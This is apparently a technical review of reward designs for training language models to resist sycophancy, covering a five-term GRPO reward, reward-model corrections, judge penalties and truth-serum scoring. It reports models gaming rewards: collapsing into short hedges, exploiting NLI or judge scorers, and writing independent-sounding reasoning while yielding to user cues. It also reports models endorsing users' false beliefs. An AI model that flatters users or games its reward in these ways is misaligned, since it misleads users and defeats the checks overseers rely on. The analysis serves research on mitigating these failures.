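| Response on basic income | *R*_p | *R*_c | *R*_pos | *R*_g | Total |
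|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against, says no | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Evidence against, neutral | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Evidence against, hedges | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Evidence against, says yes | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Evidence for, says yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Evidence for, neutral | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Evidence for, hedges | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Evidence for, says no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

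The reward contains fewer than five independent signals. Factual correctness has the same formula as context fidelity. On adversarial prompts, position consistency equals *R*_c + *R*_p − 1, so it only raises the weights of two existing terms. The reward separates pressure from evidence mainly through the baseline, which changes with the passage but not with the pressure. A single term for matching the baseline might therefore achieve much of the same effect. The ablations remove only one term at a time, so they don't test this simpler reward.

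The factual term rewards the model for matching whichever baseline belongs to the passage in the prompt, so it does not measure truth either. Because the two baselines for a question contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and the term can reward a false answer in mathematics and physics.

### When the user is right

When the evidence supports the user's opinion, the agreement penalty lowers the correct answer's score. Context fidelity and pressure resistance raise it, as does factual correctness where it applies. But a neutral answer also earns full marks for pressure resistance, so on opinion questions only context fidelity favours the correct answer over a neutral one. With equal weights, both answers score 2. If the agreement penalty has more weight than context fidelity, the neutral answer scores higher.

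The reward also favours opposing the user when the evidence is unclear. Let *S* and *A* again be the reward gaps between the right and wrong answers on supportive and adversarial prompts:

$$S=w_q+w_c+w_p-w_g,\qquad A=w_q+w_c+w_p+2w_{pos}+w_g$$

With every weight at 1, *S* is 2 and *A* is 6. A model that must answer yes or no then does best by endorsing the user's opinion only when it is more than 75% sure that the evidence supports that opinion. The training passages clearly support one answer, so this high threshold would matter mainly on less clear-cut questions. Applying position consistency to all six prompts and penalising only hedging would make the gaps equal.

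The penalty on correct agreement may be small in practice, because the NLI model tests whether the user's short opinion entails the whole response, and a response that describes the Finnish pilot contains much more than the opinion does. Mohsin and colleagues tested the matching metric on synthetic responses that always endorsed the user, and the average agreement score was only 0.0083. The penalty may therefore act mostly through its hedge detector. Context fidelity has the same weakness, since a short baseline rarely entails a longer response. Reversing the direction of the entailment test would strengthen context fidelity, but it would also penalise more correct answers for agreeing with the user.

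After training, one model appeared to lean against the user. SycophancyEval, the test set that Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, includes a measure of how much more favourably a model reviews a text when the user claims to have written it. An unbiased model scores zero. Training moved Llama-3.1's score from 0.005 to −0.018, so the model became slightly harsher on text the user claimed to have written. Mohsin and colleagues credit the agreement penalty and count this as an improvement, although −0.018 is further from zero than 0.005. With 200 test items, a change this small could also be due to chance. The other four models started with scores of 0.048 to 0.114, which shrank but stayed positive.

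### The collapse into short hedges

An early GRPO run had no minimum response length, and the model learned to write short, noncommittal answers. By step 400 the average response was under 60 tokens, and the KL divergence from the reference model had jumped to 0.74. Mohsin and colleagues explain that four similar hedges receive nearly equal rewards, so their standard deviation falls towards zero and learning stops.

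This might explain why the model kept hedging, but not why it started. It may have started because of the reward totals above. If three responses to an adversarial prompt endorse the user and the fourth hedges, their rewards are −2, −2, −2 and 1. After division by the group's standard deviation, the hedge has an advantage of +1.73. For a model that usually gives in, hedging is an easy way to raise its reward, and GRPO reinforces it strongly until the model starts to sample answers that follow the evidence.

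Nearly equal rewards don't stop learning either, because the same division magnifies small differences between them. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's updates grows as the variance of rewards within a group shrinks. Large, noisy updates would explain the jump in KL divergence better than a halt in learning would.

The final method has three safeguards:

- Any response under 60 words gets a reward of zero.
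- The KL coefficient is 0.2, four times the value that Imran and colleagues used.
- Before GRPO, a supervised warm-up trains the model on the baseline responses.

With these safeguards in place, Llama-3.1's responses averaged about 271 tokens and its KL divergence stayed near 0.004. But the safeguards conflict. The two baselines for the basic-income question are 44 and 43 words long, so the warm-up teaches the model to write responses that would score zero under the next stage's 60-word minimum. If all four responses in a group are too short, they tie at zero, which the minimum was supposed to prevent.

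Longer responses may also help models resist sycophancy without losing their ability to correct their own mistakes. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that suppressing sycophancy also suppressed self-correction when models had little room to reason, but not when they had more. Those tests used multiple-choice questions and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

### Results on unfamiliar pressure

The best evidence for the method comes from SycophancyEval, because its prompts differ from the training prompts. When the prompt suggested a wrong answer, training reduced Llama-3.1's sycophancy rate from 71.5% to 55.0%, and the rates for Llama-3, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 by 15.9 to 16.9 points. When a user asked "Are you sure?", rates were already low and fell by at most 4.3 points.

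The results for wrong suggestions need checking against the raw counts. With one response to each of 200 questions, every rate must be a multiple of 0.5%. Only two of the ten rates are, both for Llama-3.1, so the other models may have answered a different number of questions or given several responses to each. The five falls are also within one point of each other, which is surprising because each should have a sampling error of at least 2.6 points. Mohsin and colleagues report no matching test with correct suggestions, so a learned habit of opposing the suggestion could account for part of the gain.

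The gains did not extend to every kind of sycophancy. On ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social sycophancy, Mohsin and colleagues report improvements of 11 to 18 points on excessive validation and indirectness. They found no improvement in framing sycophancy, where a model accepts a questionable assumption in the user's question, or in moral sycophancy, where it sides with whichever party to a conflict is asking. They mention these results only in their conclusion and give no table, so the size of any change is unknown. They argue that avoiding these two kinds requires a model to challenge the premise of a question, while their training teaches it to resist claims of authority.

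*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) separates the two behaviours without training. It has the model identify which parts of a prompt are pressure and which are relevant information, then shifts the model's attention from the pressure to the information. Across five models, this lowered pressure-following by 18.8 points compared with the strongest baseline, and raised updating on the information by 5.5 points when the prompt contained both.

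### Results on the method's own metrics

On the held-out prompts, Mohsin and colleagues use four main metrics, all based on the NLI model that computes the reward:

- The pressure score measures contradiction between responses at the lowest and highest levels of pressure.
- Context faithfulness measures whether the baseline entails the response.
- Context flip measures contradiction between responses to the two opposing passages.
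- The agreement score averages the formula for the agreement penalty.

By these definitions, lower scores are better for pressure and agreement, and higher scores are better for the other two measures. The table gives results for Llama-3.1. The first row covers factual questions only.

| Version | Pressure | Faithfulness | Flip | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.0297 | 0.0907 | 0.3000 | 0.0000 |
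| After the warm-up | 0.1432 | 0.1042 | −0.7751 | 0.0000 |
| Full method | 0.0312 | 0.1821 | 0.4214 | 0.0000 |
| Without pressure resistance | 0.1547 | 0.1748 | 0.4081 | 0.0074 |
| Without context fidelity | 0.0481 | 0.0934 | 0.4127 | 0.0000 |
| Without position consistency | 0.0374 | 0.1712 | 0.2431 | 0.0000 |
| Without the agreement penalty | 0.0341 | 0.1834 | 0.4188 | 0.2871 |
| Without factual correctness | 0.0398 | 0.1517 | 0.4173 | 0.0000 |
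| Without the warm-up | 0.1183 | 0.0841 | 0.2014 | 0.0934 |

On factual questions, the warm-up made Llama-3.1's pressure score almost five times worse, and GRPO brought it back to slightly above where it began, so the full method did not make the model more resistant to pressure by this measure. The score improved in the other six models, and on opinion questions Llama-3.1's score fell from 0.0681 to 0.0312. But Llama-3.1's four scores after training are identical for factual and opinion questions, which suggests a copying error or that the results were pooled.

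Removing one reward term mostly worsens one metric. Mohsin and colleagues argue that if the model were merely exploiting the NLI scorer, removing any term would worsen every metric. But each metric closely mirrors one of the terms, so this pattern would appear whether or not the model was exploiting the scorer. Removing context fidelity also has a different effect from removing factual correctness, even though the two terms share a formula. A simple explanation is that context fidelity applies to all four subjects and factual correctness to only two.

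The main text and the appendix define two of the metrics differently. The appendix defines context faithfulness as entailment between the responses to the two opposing passages, so a higher score means the model pays less attention to the evidence. It defines context flip as the correlation of that score with the level of pressure. The table reports a context flip of −0.7751, which is possible for a correlation but not for the average of probabilities described in the main text. If the appendix is right, faithfulness got worse when its score rose from 0.0907 to 0.1821. The synthetic test also follows the appendix's definition, since a perfectly resistant model scored 0.0013 for faithfulness.

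A model can also get a good pressure score by giving in at the lowest level of pressure, because its answers then have little left to change at the highest. On factual questions, synthetic responses that always agreed with the user scored 0.0752, better than the untrained Llama-3's 0.1124 (lower is better).

Stance consistency, the share of responses that do not clearly contradict the baseline, is easier to interpret. Averaged over seven models, it rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinion questions. These are small gains from a high starting point, and a noncommittal reply can count as consistent because it contradicts nothing. For Llama-3.1 on factual questions, the overall figure fell from 97.1% to 96.9% after training, but the average across the three levels of pressure rose from 96.8% to 97.9%.

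### Adding the terms before or after normalisation

Mohsin and colleagues separate the terms but add them up before GRPO computes the advantages. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that this order can hide how many rewards a response earned. Suppose two responses are scored on two rewards, each 0 or 1, and one response earns neither. Standard GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other response earns one reward or both. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) instead normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results, so a response that earns both gets +1.41. A final step rescales advantages over the whole batch. *BalCapRL* (2026) extends the argument to continuous rewards, where GRPO gives equal advantages to responses with equal totals, regardless of how the terms make up those totals.

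In five runs of training Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation preserves the size of a penalty when there are only two reward values, but in this experiment the model never learned the required format and scored 0% on it.

Other results are mixed. *Two is better than one* (2026) also found that accuracy fell when the rewards were summed first, because one reward dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten. But in the coding tests in *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 points of each other on three model sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points only on the largest. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), one team reports from its training logs that GDPO with five rewards failed because it diluted the signal for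 correctness.

None of these experiments trained a model to resist pressure, but the arithmetic suggests that GDPO would not resolve the five-term reward's conflict over correct agreement. When the evidence supports the user, the context fidelity term rewards a clear "yes" and the agreement term penalises it. If the two terms have equal weights and mirror each other exactly, they still cancel after separate normalisation. The same happens in an example from Liu and colleagues, where three responses receive 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. They say GDPO gives these responses non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards add up to zero.

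Separate normalisation would also magnify terms that hardly vary. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that GDPO in effect divides each reward's weight by its standard deviation on that prompt. Small random differences in an NLI score could then count as much as a real change of position.

Olaleye and colleagues propose removing the correlations between rewards before adding them. This produced a higher training reward than GDPO with three or four rewards, but did not improve accuracy on held-out tests. The method is risky when two terms are almost the same, as context fidelity and factual correctness are, because it can make the smaller of their weights negative. In a mathematics experiment with two nearly identical rewards, the formatting reward, which had the smaller weight, fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. Anyone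 using this method on the five-term reward would need to merge the near-duplicate terms first.

Making one reward conditional on another may be more useful. Liu and colleagues found that models optimised an easy reward for short answers to the detriment of a harder one for correct answers, and halving the weight of the easy reward made little difference. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, GDPO's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. *What Broke & Why* also recommends giving secondary rewards only when the answer is correct. The minimum length in the five-term design does the reverse, because a correct answer receives no reward unless it is long enough. A bonus for adequate length, given only when the response takes the side the evidence supports, would discourage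 short hedges without giving a correct 44-word answer zero reward.

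## Subtracting agreement from a learned reward

Open-ended questions usually have no answer key, so developers train on a reward model's score, which may itself increase with agreement. Several designs correct for this, either by subtracting a measure of agreement from the score or by changing the reward model so that agreement no longer raises the score.

### When optimisation increases agreement

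Shapira and colleagues work out when training on a learned reward makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt *x* in which the user states a false belief, and let *A* be 1 if the response endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. With reward *r* and a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, and a smaller β exaggerates the differences. The rate of agreement therefore changes by

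$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(A,\;e^{r/\beta}\bigr)}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{r/\beta}\bigr]}$$

with both quantities computed over the starting policy's responses. Agreement rises if agreeing responses are over-represented among the high-scoring responses that the model already writes.

When β is large, so that training changes the model only slightly, the condition for agreement to rise simplifies to a positive mean gap Δ, which is the average reward of agreeing responses minus the average reward of correcting ones. If the starting policy agrees with probability *p*, training changes that probability by about *p*(1 − *p*)Δ/β.

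Suppose every agreeing response scores 1.2 and every correcting one scores 1.0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap of 0.2 arises when raters choose the agreeing response in only 55% of comparisons. The table shows how often the optimal policy agrees, for two starting policies.

| KL coefficient β | Starting rate 30% | Starting rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 6.9% |
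| 0.05 | 96% | 36% |

A slight preference among raters can therefore become near-total agreement, although real training usually stops short of the optimum. Shapira and colleagues say that amplification effectively disappears when the starting policy is confident in its answer, but the last column shows that this holds only under weak optimisation.

The mean gap can also be negative when training increases agreement, so a developer who checks only average scores could miss the increase. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses are mild and each beats a correcting response 60% of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the bad responses lower the mean gap to −0.09. Weak optimisation would reduce agreement. At β = 1, however, agreement rises from 30% to 37%, because training makes the bad responses rarer and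 the mild ones more common.

To measure how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took questions from SycophancyEval and generated 128 responses to each, half under an instruction to support the user and half under an instruction to be accurate. They scored the responses with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, with similar shares for all three models.

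They then sampled several responses per prompt from a separate model and kept the highest-scoring one. Drawing more samples made the selected response more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on the others, which matches the theory.

The 30% to 40% figure is rough. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to support the user also produces an encouraging tone, which a reward model may score higher for its own sake. Some of their prompts also contain no false belief to correct, such as a template in which the user suggests the correct answer and a printed example that asks for the model's favourite colour.

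Shapira and colleagues suggest having different people write the prompts and rate the responses, which would leave the reward formula unchanged. If one person does both, a misconception in the prompt is likely to influence the rating too. They conjecture that separate raters would produce a less sycophantic reward, but they have not tested this.

### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction for training. They require that the trained model agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. Among all policies that meet this condition, they pick the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. Training reaches that policy if the reward becomes

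$$r(x,y)-\lambda(x)\,A(x,y),\qquad \lambda(x)=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

on prompts with a false belief and stays the same on all others. Here *m*₁ is the average of *e*^(*r*/β) over the starting policy's agreeing responses and *m*₀ the average over its correcting ones. When all agreeing responses score 1.2 and all correcting ones 1.0, the penalty is 0.2 and the rate of agreement stays at 30%. In the example with the misleading mean gap, the penalty at β = 1 is 0.30, so the formula catches the increase that the average missed.

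The penalty lowers the probability of all agreeing responses by the same factor, so what ordinary training taught the model about tone, detail or clarity still determines which agreeing response is most likely, and which correction is. But the penalty only prevents agreement from increasing. A starting model that endorses 30% of false beliefs still endorses 30% afterwards, and much cue-following is already present before preference training.

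The derivation assumes exact optimisation and a reliable yes-or-no detector of agreement. It also needs a separate penalty for every prompt, which would take a lot of resources to estimate and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore offer a version with one penalty for all false beliefs, set so that agreement does not rise on average. However, if the reward favours correction on most prompts, average agreement can fall during training, and the required penalty is then zero even though agreement rises on the minority of prompts with a positive gap.

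They have not trained a model with either version. As evidence that such penalties can work, they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who measured agreement with a linear probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activations, and subtracted its output from the reward. The adjusted reward reduced sycophancy when used to select the highest-scoring of several sampled responses.

### Whether the correction spares true beliefs

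In principle, Shapira and colleagues' correction does not penalise agreement with true beliefs, because it applies only to prompts known to contain a false one. But applying it requires knowing which beliefs are false, and a developer who knows that could often reward correctness directly. The obvious shortcut is to penalise all agreement, whether the belief is true or false.

To compare the choices, suppose a correct response earns 1 and agreement with the user adds 1.2, whether or not the user is right. Agreeing with a false belief then earns 0.2 more than correcting it, as before. The last row applies the threshold from the earlier payoff analysis to a model that cannot infer from the prompt whether the user is right.

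| Response | Learned reward | 0.2 off agreement with false beliefs | 1.2 off all agreement | 2 off all agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a false belief | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Corrects a false belief | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Agrees with a true belief | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Rejects a true belief | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreeing is best when the user is right with probability | any | above 0% | above 50% | above 90% |

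The minimal correction removes the incentive to endorse false beliefs but leaves a large reward for endorsing true ones. A model that is unsure which kind it faces therefore still maximises its expected reward by always agreeing. This problem does not arise in Shapira and colleagues' theory because it optimises each prompt separately, as if the model could learn a different behaviour for each.

A uniform deduction of 1.2 does better, without anyone checking the user's belief, because it removes exactly what the reward model had added for agreement. A larger deduction can reward the model for rejecting correct answers. At 2, the model should reject the user's answer even when it thinks the user is 85% likely to be right. Above 2.2, it should contradict users it knows to be right.

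Subtracting a fixed amount for agreement is correct only if the reward model over-rewards agreement by the same amount on every prompt. The measured gaps differ in sign from prompt to prompt, which may be because the reward for a correct answer varies, the reward for agreement varies, or both. If the reward for agreement varies, any fixed deduction will be too small on some prompts and will penalise justified agreement on others.

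### Removing a direction from the reward model

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) change the reward model's internal representation instead of its output. They call this method mechanistic reward shaping and apply it to agreement.

1. They show the reward model questions in which the user suggests an answer, paired with a response that gives the suggested answer and one that gives another answer.
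2. They record the final-layer activation at the last token of each response, a vector **h**.
3. They subtract the average vector for disagreeing responses from the average for agreeing ones and scale the result to length 1. This vector, **p**, is the probe.
4. When scoring a new response, they remove the component of its activation that lies along **p**:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}}=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

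If the reward is a linear function of the activation, with weights **w**, the new reward equals the old one minus (**w**ᵀ**p**)(**p**ᵀ**h**). The method is then a probe penalty whose weight, **w**ᵀ**p**, comes from the reward model, so the developer does not have to choose λ. It still depends on the quality of the probe, because correct answers lose reward too if they also tend to lie further along **p**.

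Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench2 leaderboard, on four question-answering benchmarks. The method often worked well for simple biases. On grade-school mathematics problems, the Allen Institute for AI's 8-billion-parameter reward model preferred a correct answer to a wrong one 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56.2% when it was verbose. Removing the length direction raised accuracy for verbose answers to 75.5% without lowering it for concise ones. Adding a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer lowered the five models' accuracy by 9 to 31 points, and removing the hedging direction almost eliminated that drop.

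Results for answer position were mixed. The spread in accuracy across four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for the older DeBERTa model on the mathematics questions but did not change for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing the directions for length, position, hedging and stated confidence together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The method worked poorly on two biases: agreement with the user, and a preference for the writing style of particular language models. The next table averages the agreement results over the four benchmarks. "Caves" is how often the reward model prefers the user's wrong suggestion on questions it otherwise gets right. "Accepts help" is how often it prefers the user's correct suggestion on questions it otherwise gets wrong.

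| Reward model | Caves, before | Caves, after | Accepts help, before | Accepts help, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |

Every model lost more in help than it gained in resistance. Some results also went against the averages. On the mathematics questions, AllenAI's model gave in 88.7% of the time after the correction, up from 75.6%.

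Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement overlaps with useful signals in the activations. Most of the caving survived the correction, which is stronger evidence for this than the loss of help. The corrected models still caved on these questions 18% to 64% of the time, whereas a reward model that ignored suggestions entirely would never do so. The loss of help would not prove the overlap on its own, because a model that ignored suggestions would lose that help too.

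A second test suggests why a better probe may be hard to build. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish activations for agreement with a correct suggestion from those for agreement with a wrong one. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance. Scores across the five models ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, whereas the scores for length were above 0.99 in four of them. At the layer they examined, a linear probe can detect that a response agrees with the user but has little information about whether the agreement is justified. The classifier did best on Skywork-Qwen-8B, which also gave in to wrong suggestions least.

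### Training the score to be independent of agreement

A linear probe can miss a bias that the activations encode non-linearly. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) try to remove non-linear traces as well during reward model training, in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. Their method, Debiasing via Information optimization for RMs (DIR), uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another and is zero only if the two are independent.

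Each training example is a pair of responses, one preferred and one rejected, with a label *b* for the bias, such as which of the two is longer. A small neural network *q* learns to predict *b* from **d**, the difference between the reward model's activations for the two responses. The reward model then trains on its usual preference loss plus a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Bigl[\log q(b_i\mid \mathbf{d}_i)-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j\mid \mathbf{d}_i)\Bigr]$$

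where *B* is the number of pairs in the batch. The first term is high when *q* predicts the pair's own label well, and the second is high when labels from other pairs would fit just as well. Lowering the difference pushes the reward model towards activations that do not reveal the bias. Li and colleagues print this loss with the opposite sign, which would strengthen the bias if someone implemented it literally. Since their stated aim is to reduce the association, this is presumably a misprint.

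A standard reward model trained on deliberately biased data scored bold text above the same text without bold 89.0% of the time. DIR reduced this to 51.2%, close to the ideal of 50%. It had a modest effect on length bias, lowering the correlation between length and reward from 0.533 to 0.468.

To study sycophancy, Li and colleagues inserted the sentence "Yes, you are right." at the start of some training responses, varying how often those responses were the preferred ones. They tested the reward models on ordinary pairs and on pairs where only the rejected response began with the sentence. The table shows accuracy for the three settings in which 80% of the training data was contaminated this way.

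| Sentence marks the preferred response in training | Standard, ordinary pairs | Standard, sentence on rejected | DIR, ordinary pairs | DIR, sentence on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 86.4% | 79.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| 50% of the time | 86.3% | 85.3% | 86.2% | 90.3% |
| 30% of the time | 82.3% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 92.2% |

The first row supports the method, since the sentence lowered the standard model's accuracy by 6.7 points and DIR's by only 1.0. But higher accuracy in the last column is not always better, as Li and colleagues assume, because a reward model that ignored the sentence would score the same on both kinds of pair. In the second row, where the sentence was uninformative in training, DIR gained 4.1 points when the sentence marked the rejected response. This suggests that DIR had learned to count the sentence against a response, which is opposition again, this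 time in the reward model. Li and colleagues report no error bars, so some of the gap may be noise. Putting the sentence on preferred responses would test for opposition directly.

The test also uses a fixed phrase rather than agreement with a belief. A response can begin with "Yes, you are right." when the user has asserted nothing, and it can endorse a false belief without using those words. Li and colleagues trained policies with their length-corrected reward model, but their sycophancy results cover only the reward model.

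Using real agreement as the label *b* would also limit the reward model's accuracy when users are usually right. Suppose users are right 80% of the time and each pair contains one response that agrees with the user and one that contradicts them, so the agreeing response is better in 80% of pairs. A reward model whose choices were independent of agreement would pick the agreeing response only half the time, so it could be right in at most 70% of pairs. Independence does not limit accuracy if the training data contains as many wrong beliefs as right ones, which is the same balance that penalties on multiple-choice cues require.

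### Penalties from a judge model

Instead of reading activations, a second language model can read each response and give it a sycophancy score *s* from 0 to 100. The training reward becomes

$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{s(x,y)}{100}$$

Subtracting a judge's score from the learned reward requires no access to the reward model's internals, and it can cover flattery or soft endorsement that no answer key captures. Its effect depends on what the judge is instructed to score. For example, the judge could score whether the response agrees with the user, or whether the reasoning relies on the user's belief, whatever the final answer.

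The following table shows both applied to the Great Wall question. It assumes a reward of 1 for a correct answer, λ = 1, and a judge that always gives either 0 or 100.

| User's belief | Response | Judge scores agreement | Judge scores reliance on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not visible (true) | Agrees, after considering the eye's resolution | 0 | 1 |
| Not visible (true) | Agrees, because the user said so | 0 | 0 |
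| Not visible (true) | Says it is visible | 0 | 0 |
| Visible (false) | Agrees, because the user said so | −1 | −1 |
| Visible (false) | Says it is not visible | 1 | 1 |

Subtracting a judge's agreement score from the reward removes the whole reward for a correct answer that the user already believes. The model then gets the same reward for contradicting a correct user as for agreeing, and if it has any doubt that the user is right, contradicting has the higher expected reward. Agreement penalties fail mainly in this way, whether a judge or a probe detects the agreement.

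A judge that scores reliance avoids this. It can even distinguish a correct answer that the model worked out from one that it accepted from a hint, which a correct-answer reward treats alike. But the reward now depends on what the model writes about its reasons, so a model can earn the full reward by accepting the user's answer and then writing an independent-sounding argument for it. This is a realistic outcome, because the supervised model in Wang and colleagues' experiment wrote statements of independence while accepting wrong authority cues. Shapira and colleagues similarly warn that training against any practical detector risks exploiting its systematic errors.

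GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify those errors. Suppose four responses to a prompt are all correct and the judge scores them 0, 5, 5 and 10, perhaps because of a polite phrase. The first response then has an advantage of +1.41 and the last −1.41, compared with +0.05 and −0.05 without the division.

OpenAI has described both the problem and this kind of remedy. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too agreeable. In its post-mortem the following month, it partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward signal that was keeping sycophancy in check. In the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that it had scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. The card omits the scoring instructions, so outsiders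 cannot tell from it whether the score also penalised agreement with users who were right. OpenAI could show whether it did by reporting how often the model accepted users' correct beliefs before and after training.

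## Scoring answers against the model's other samples

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, score each response against the model's other responses to the same prompt, so they don't need a probe or a judge model to recognise agreement. Their reward uses no answer key and, unlike rate matching, no clean prompt. They argue that it still rewards a model for giving the answer it believes instead of the one the user wants.

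The scoring rule comes from survey research. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, designed it for questions whose answers nobody can check. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested it in several studies and described its use for private matters such as opinions, tastes and behaviour.

### How the rule pays an answer

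Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores higher when it is more common than the respondents predicted, so a minority answer can outscore the most popular one.

According to Marginal Revolution's *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004), Prelec explains that honesty is rewarded because people who truly hold an opinion tend to give higher estimates of how many others share it. Suppose a population is equally likely to contain 70% or 30% supporters of some proposal. A supporter treats her own view as evidence and expects 58% support, while an opponent expects 42%. The supporter therefore expects the average prediction of support to be about 51%, which is below the 58% she expects. So she sees "support" as the answer most likely to be surprisingly common. An opponent reasons the same way about opposition.

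Mytsyk and colleagues use the 64 responses in a GRPO group as the respondents. Let x̄ₖ be the share of the group that gives answer *k*, and ȳₖ the geometric mean of the shares that the responses predicted for it. A response *i* that answers *k* and predicts a share *y*ᵢⱼ for each possible answer *j* receives

$$r_i=\underbrace{\log\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}}_{\text{information score}}+\underbrace{\sum_j \bar x_j\log\frac{y_{ij}}{\bar x_j}}_{\text{prediction score}}$$

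The information score is positive when the answer is more common than predicted. The prediction score is zero for an exact forecast and negative otherwise.

Suppose a user claims that the Great Wall is visible from space, and the model answers four times. Two of the answers are "yes". The geometric means of the predictions are 69% for "yes" and 28% for "no".

| Answer | Predicted share of "yes" | Information score | Prediction score | Reward |
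|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 60% | +0.57 | −0.02 | +0.55 |
| No | 60% | +0.57 | −0.02 | +0.55 |
| Yes | 80% | −0.33 | −0.22 | −0.55 |
| Yes | 80% | −0.33 | −0.22 | −0.55 |

The update makes the correct answer more likely, although no one has labelled it as correct. But this depends on the predictions. With the same four answers, if the "no" responses predict 20% and the "yes" responses 40%, the rewards reverse and following the user earns +0.55. The rule favours resistance when the group's predictions overestimate how often responses follow the user.

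### The three theorems

The proofs treat each response as a Bayesian respondent that draws a private signal from the model's belief, which is a probability distribution over answers. The respondent does not know this distribution, but it can infer something about the others' signals from its own. An honest respondent reports its signal, while a sycophantic one reports the user's view whatever its signal. Each respondent is sycophantic with the same probability, independently of the others.

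Under these assumptions, Mytsyk and colleagues prove three results:

1. **Predictions.** The prediction that earns the most is the response's honest forecast, whichever answer it gives. This holds at any group size if the two scores have equal weight.
2. **Answers.** In a large enough group, an honest answer earns more on average than a sycophantic one, both among honest responses and in a group that mixes the two kinds.
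3. **Coordination.** In the limit of a large group, no answering rule that all responses share can raise the average information score above what honesty earns.

Equal weights matter because each response contributes to the averages used to score it. A response could make its answer look more surprising by predicting a low share for that answer, but giving the answer also slightly raises its actual share. With equal weights, these two effects cancel exactly.

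The coordination theorem has an exception on two-option questions, where a model that states the opposite of its belief in every response in a group earns as much reward as an honest one. Mytsyk and colleagues expect training to stay near honesty because an instruction-tuned model starts there and because mixing honest and reversed answers earns less than giving only one kind.

### Where a real model departs from the assumptions

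Their training prompt has the model predict what percentage of "people on Earth" will say "true", rather than how the other samples will answer, because a language model has no natural population of peers to refer to. This matters when the model knows that most people would get a question right but gives the user's wrong answer anyway. Its prediction then understates how often the group of samples follows the user, which is the condition under which following is rewarded.

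The separation of honest and sycophantic responses is also doubtful. Mytsyk and colleagues support it with responses whose reasoning reaches one conclusion but whose final answer is the opposite. But in one of their printed debates, a user says only that they disagree, and the disagreement is described as "valid" in the untrained model's reasoning before the answer changes. The pressure changed the reasoning in that case, so a response faithful to the reasoning would still agree with the user.

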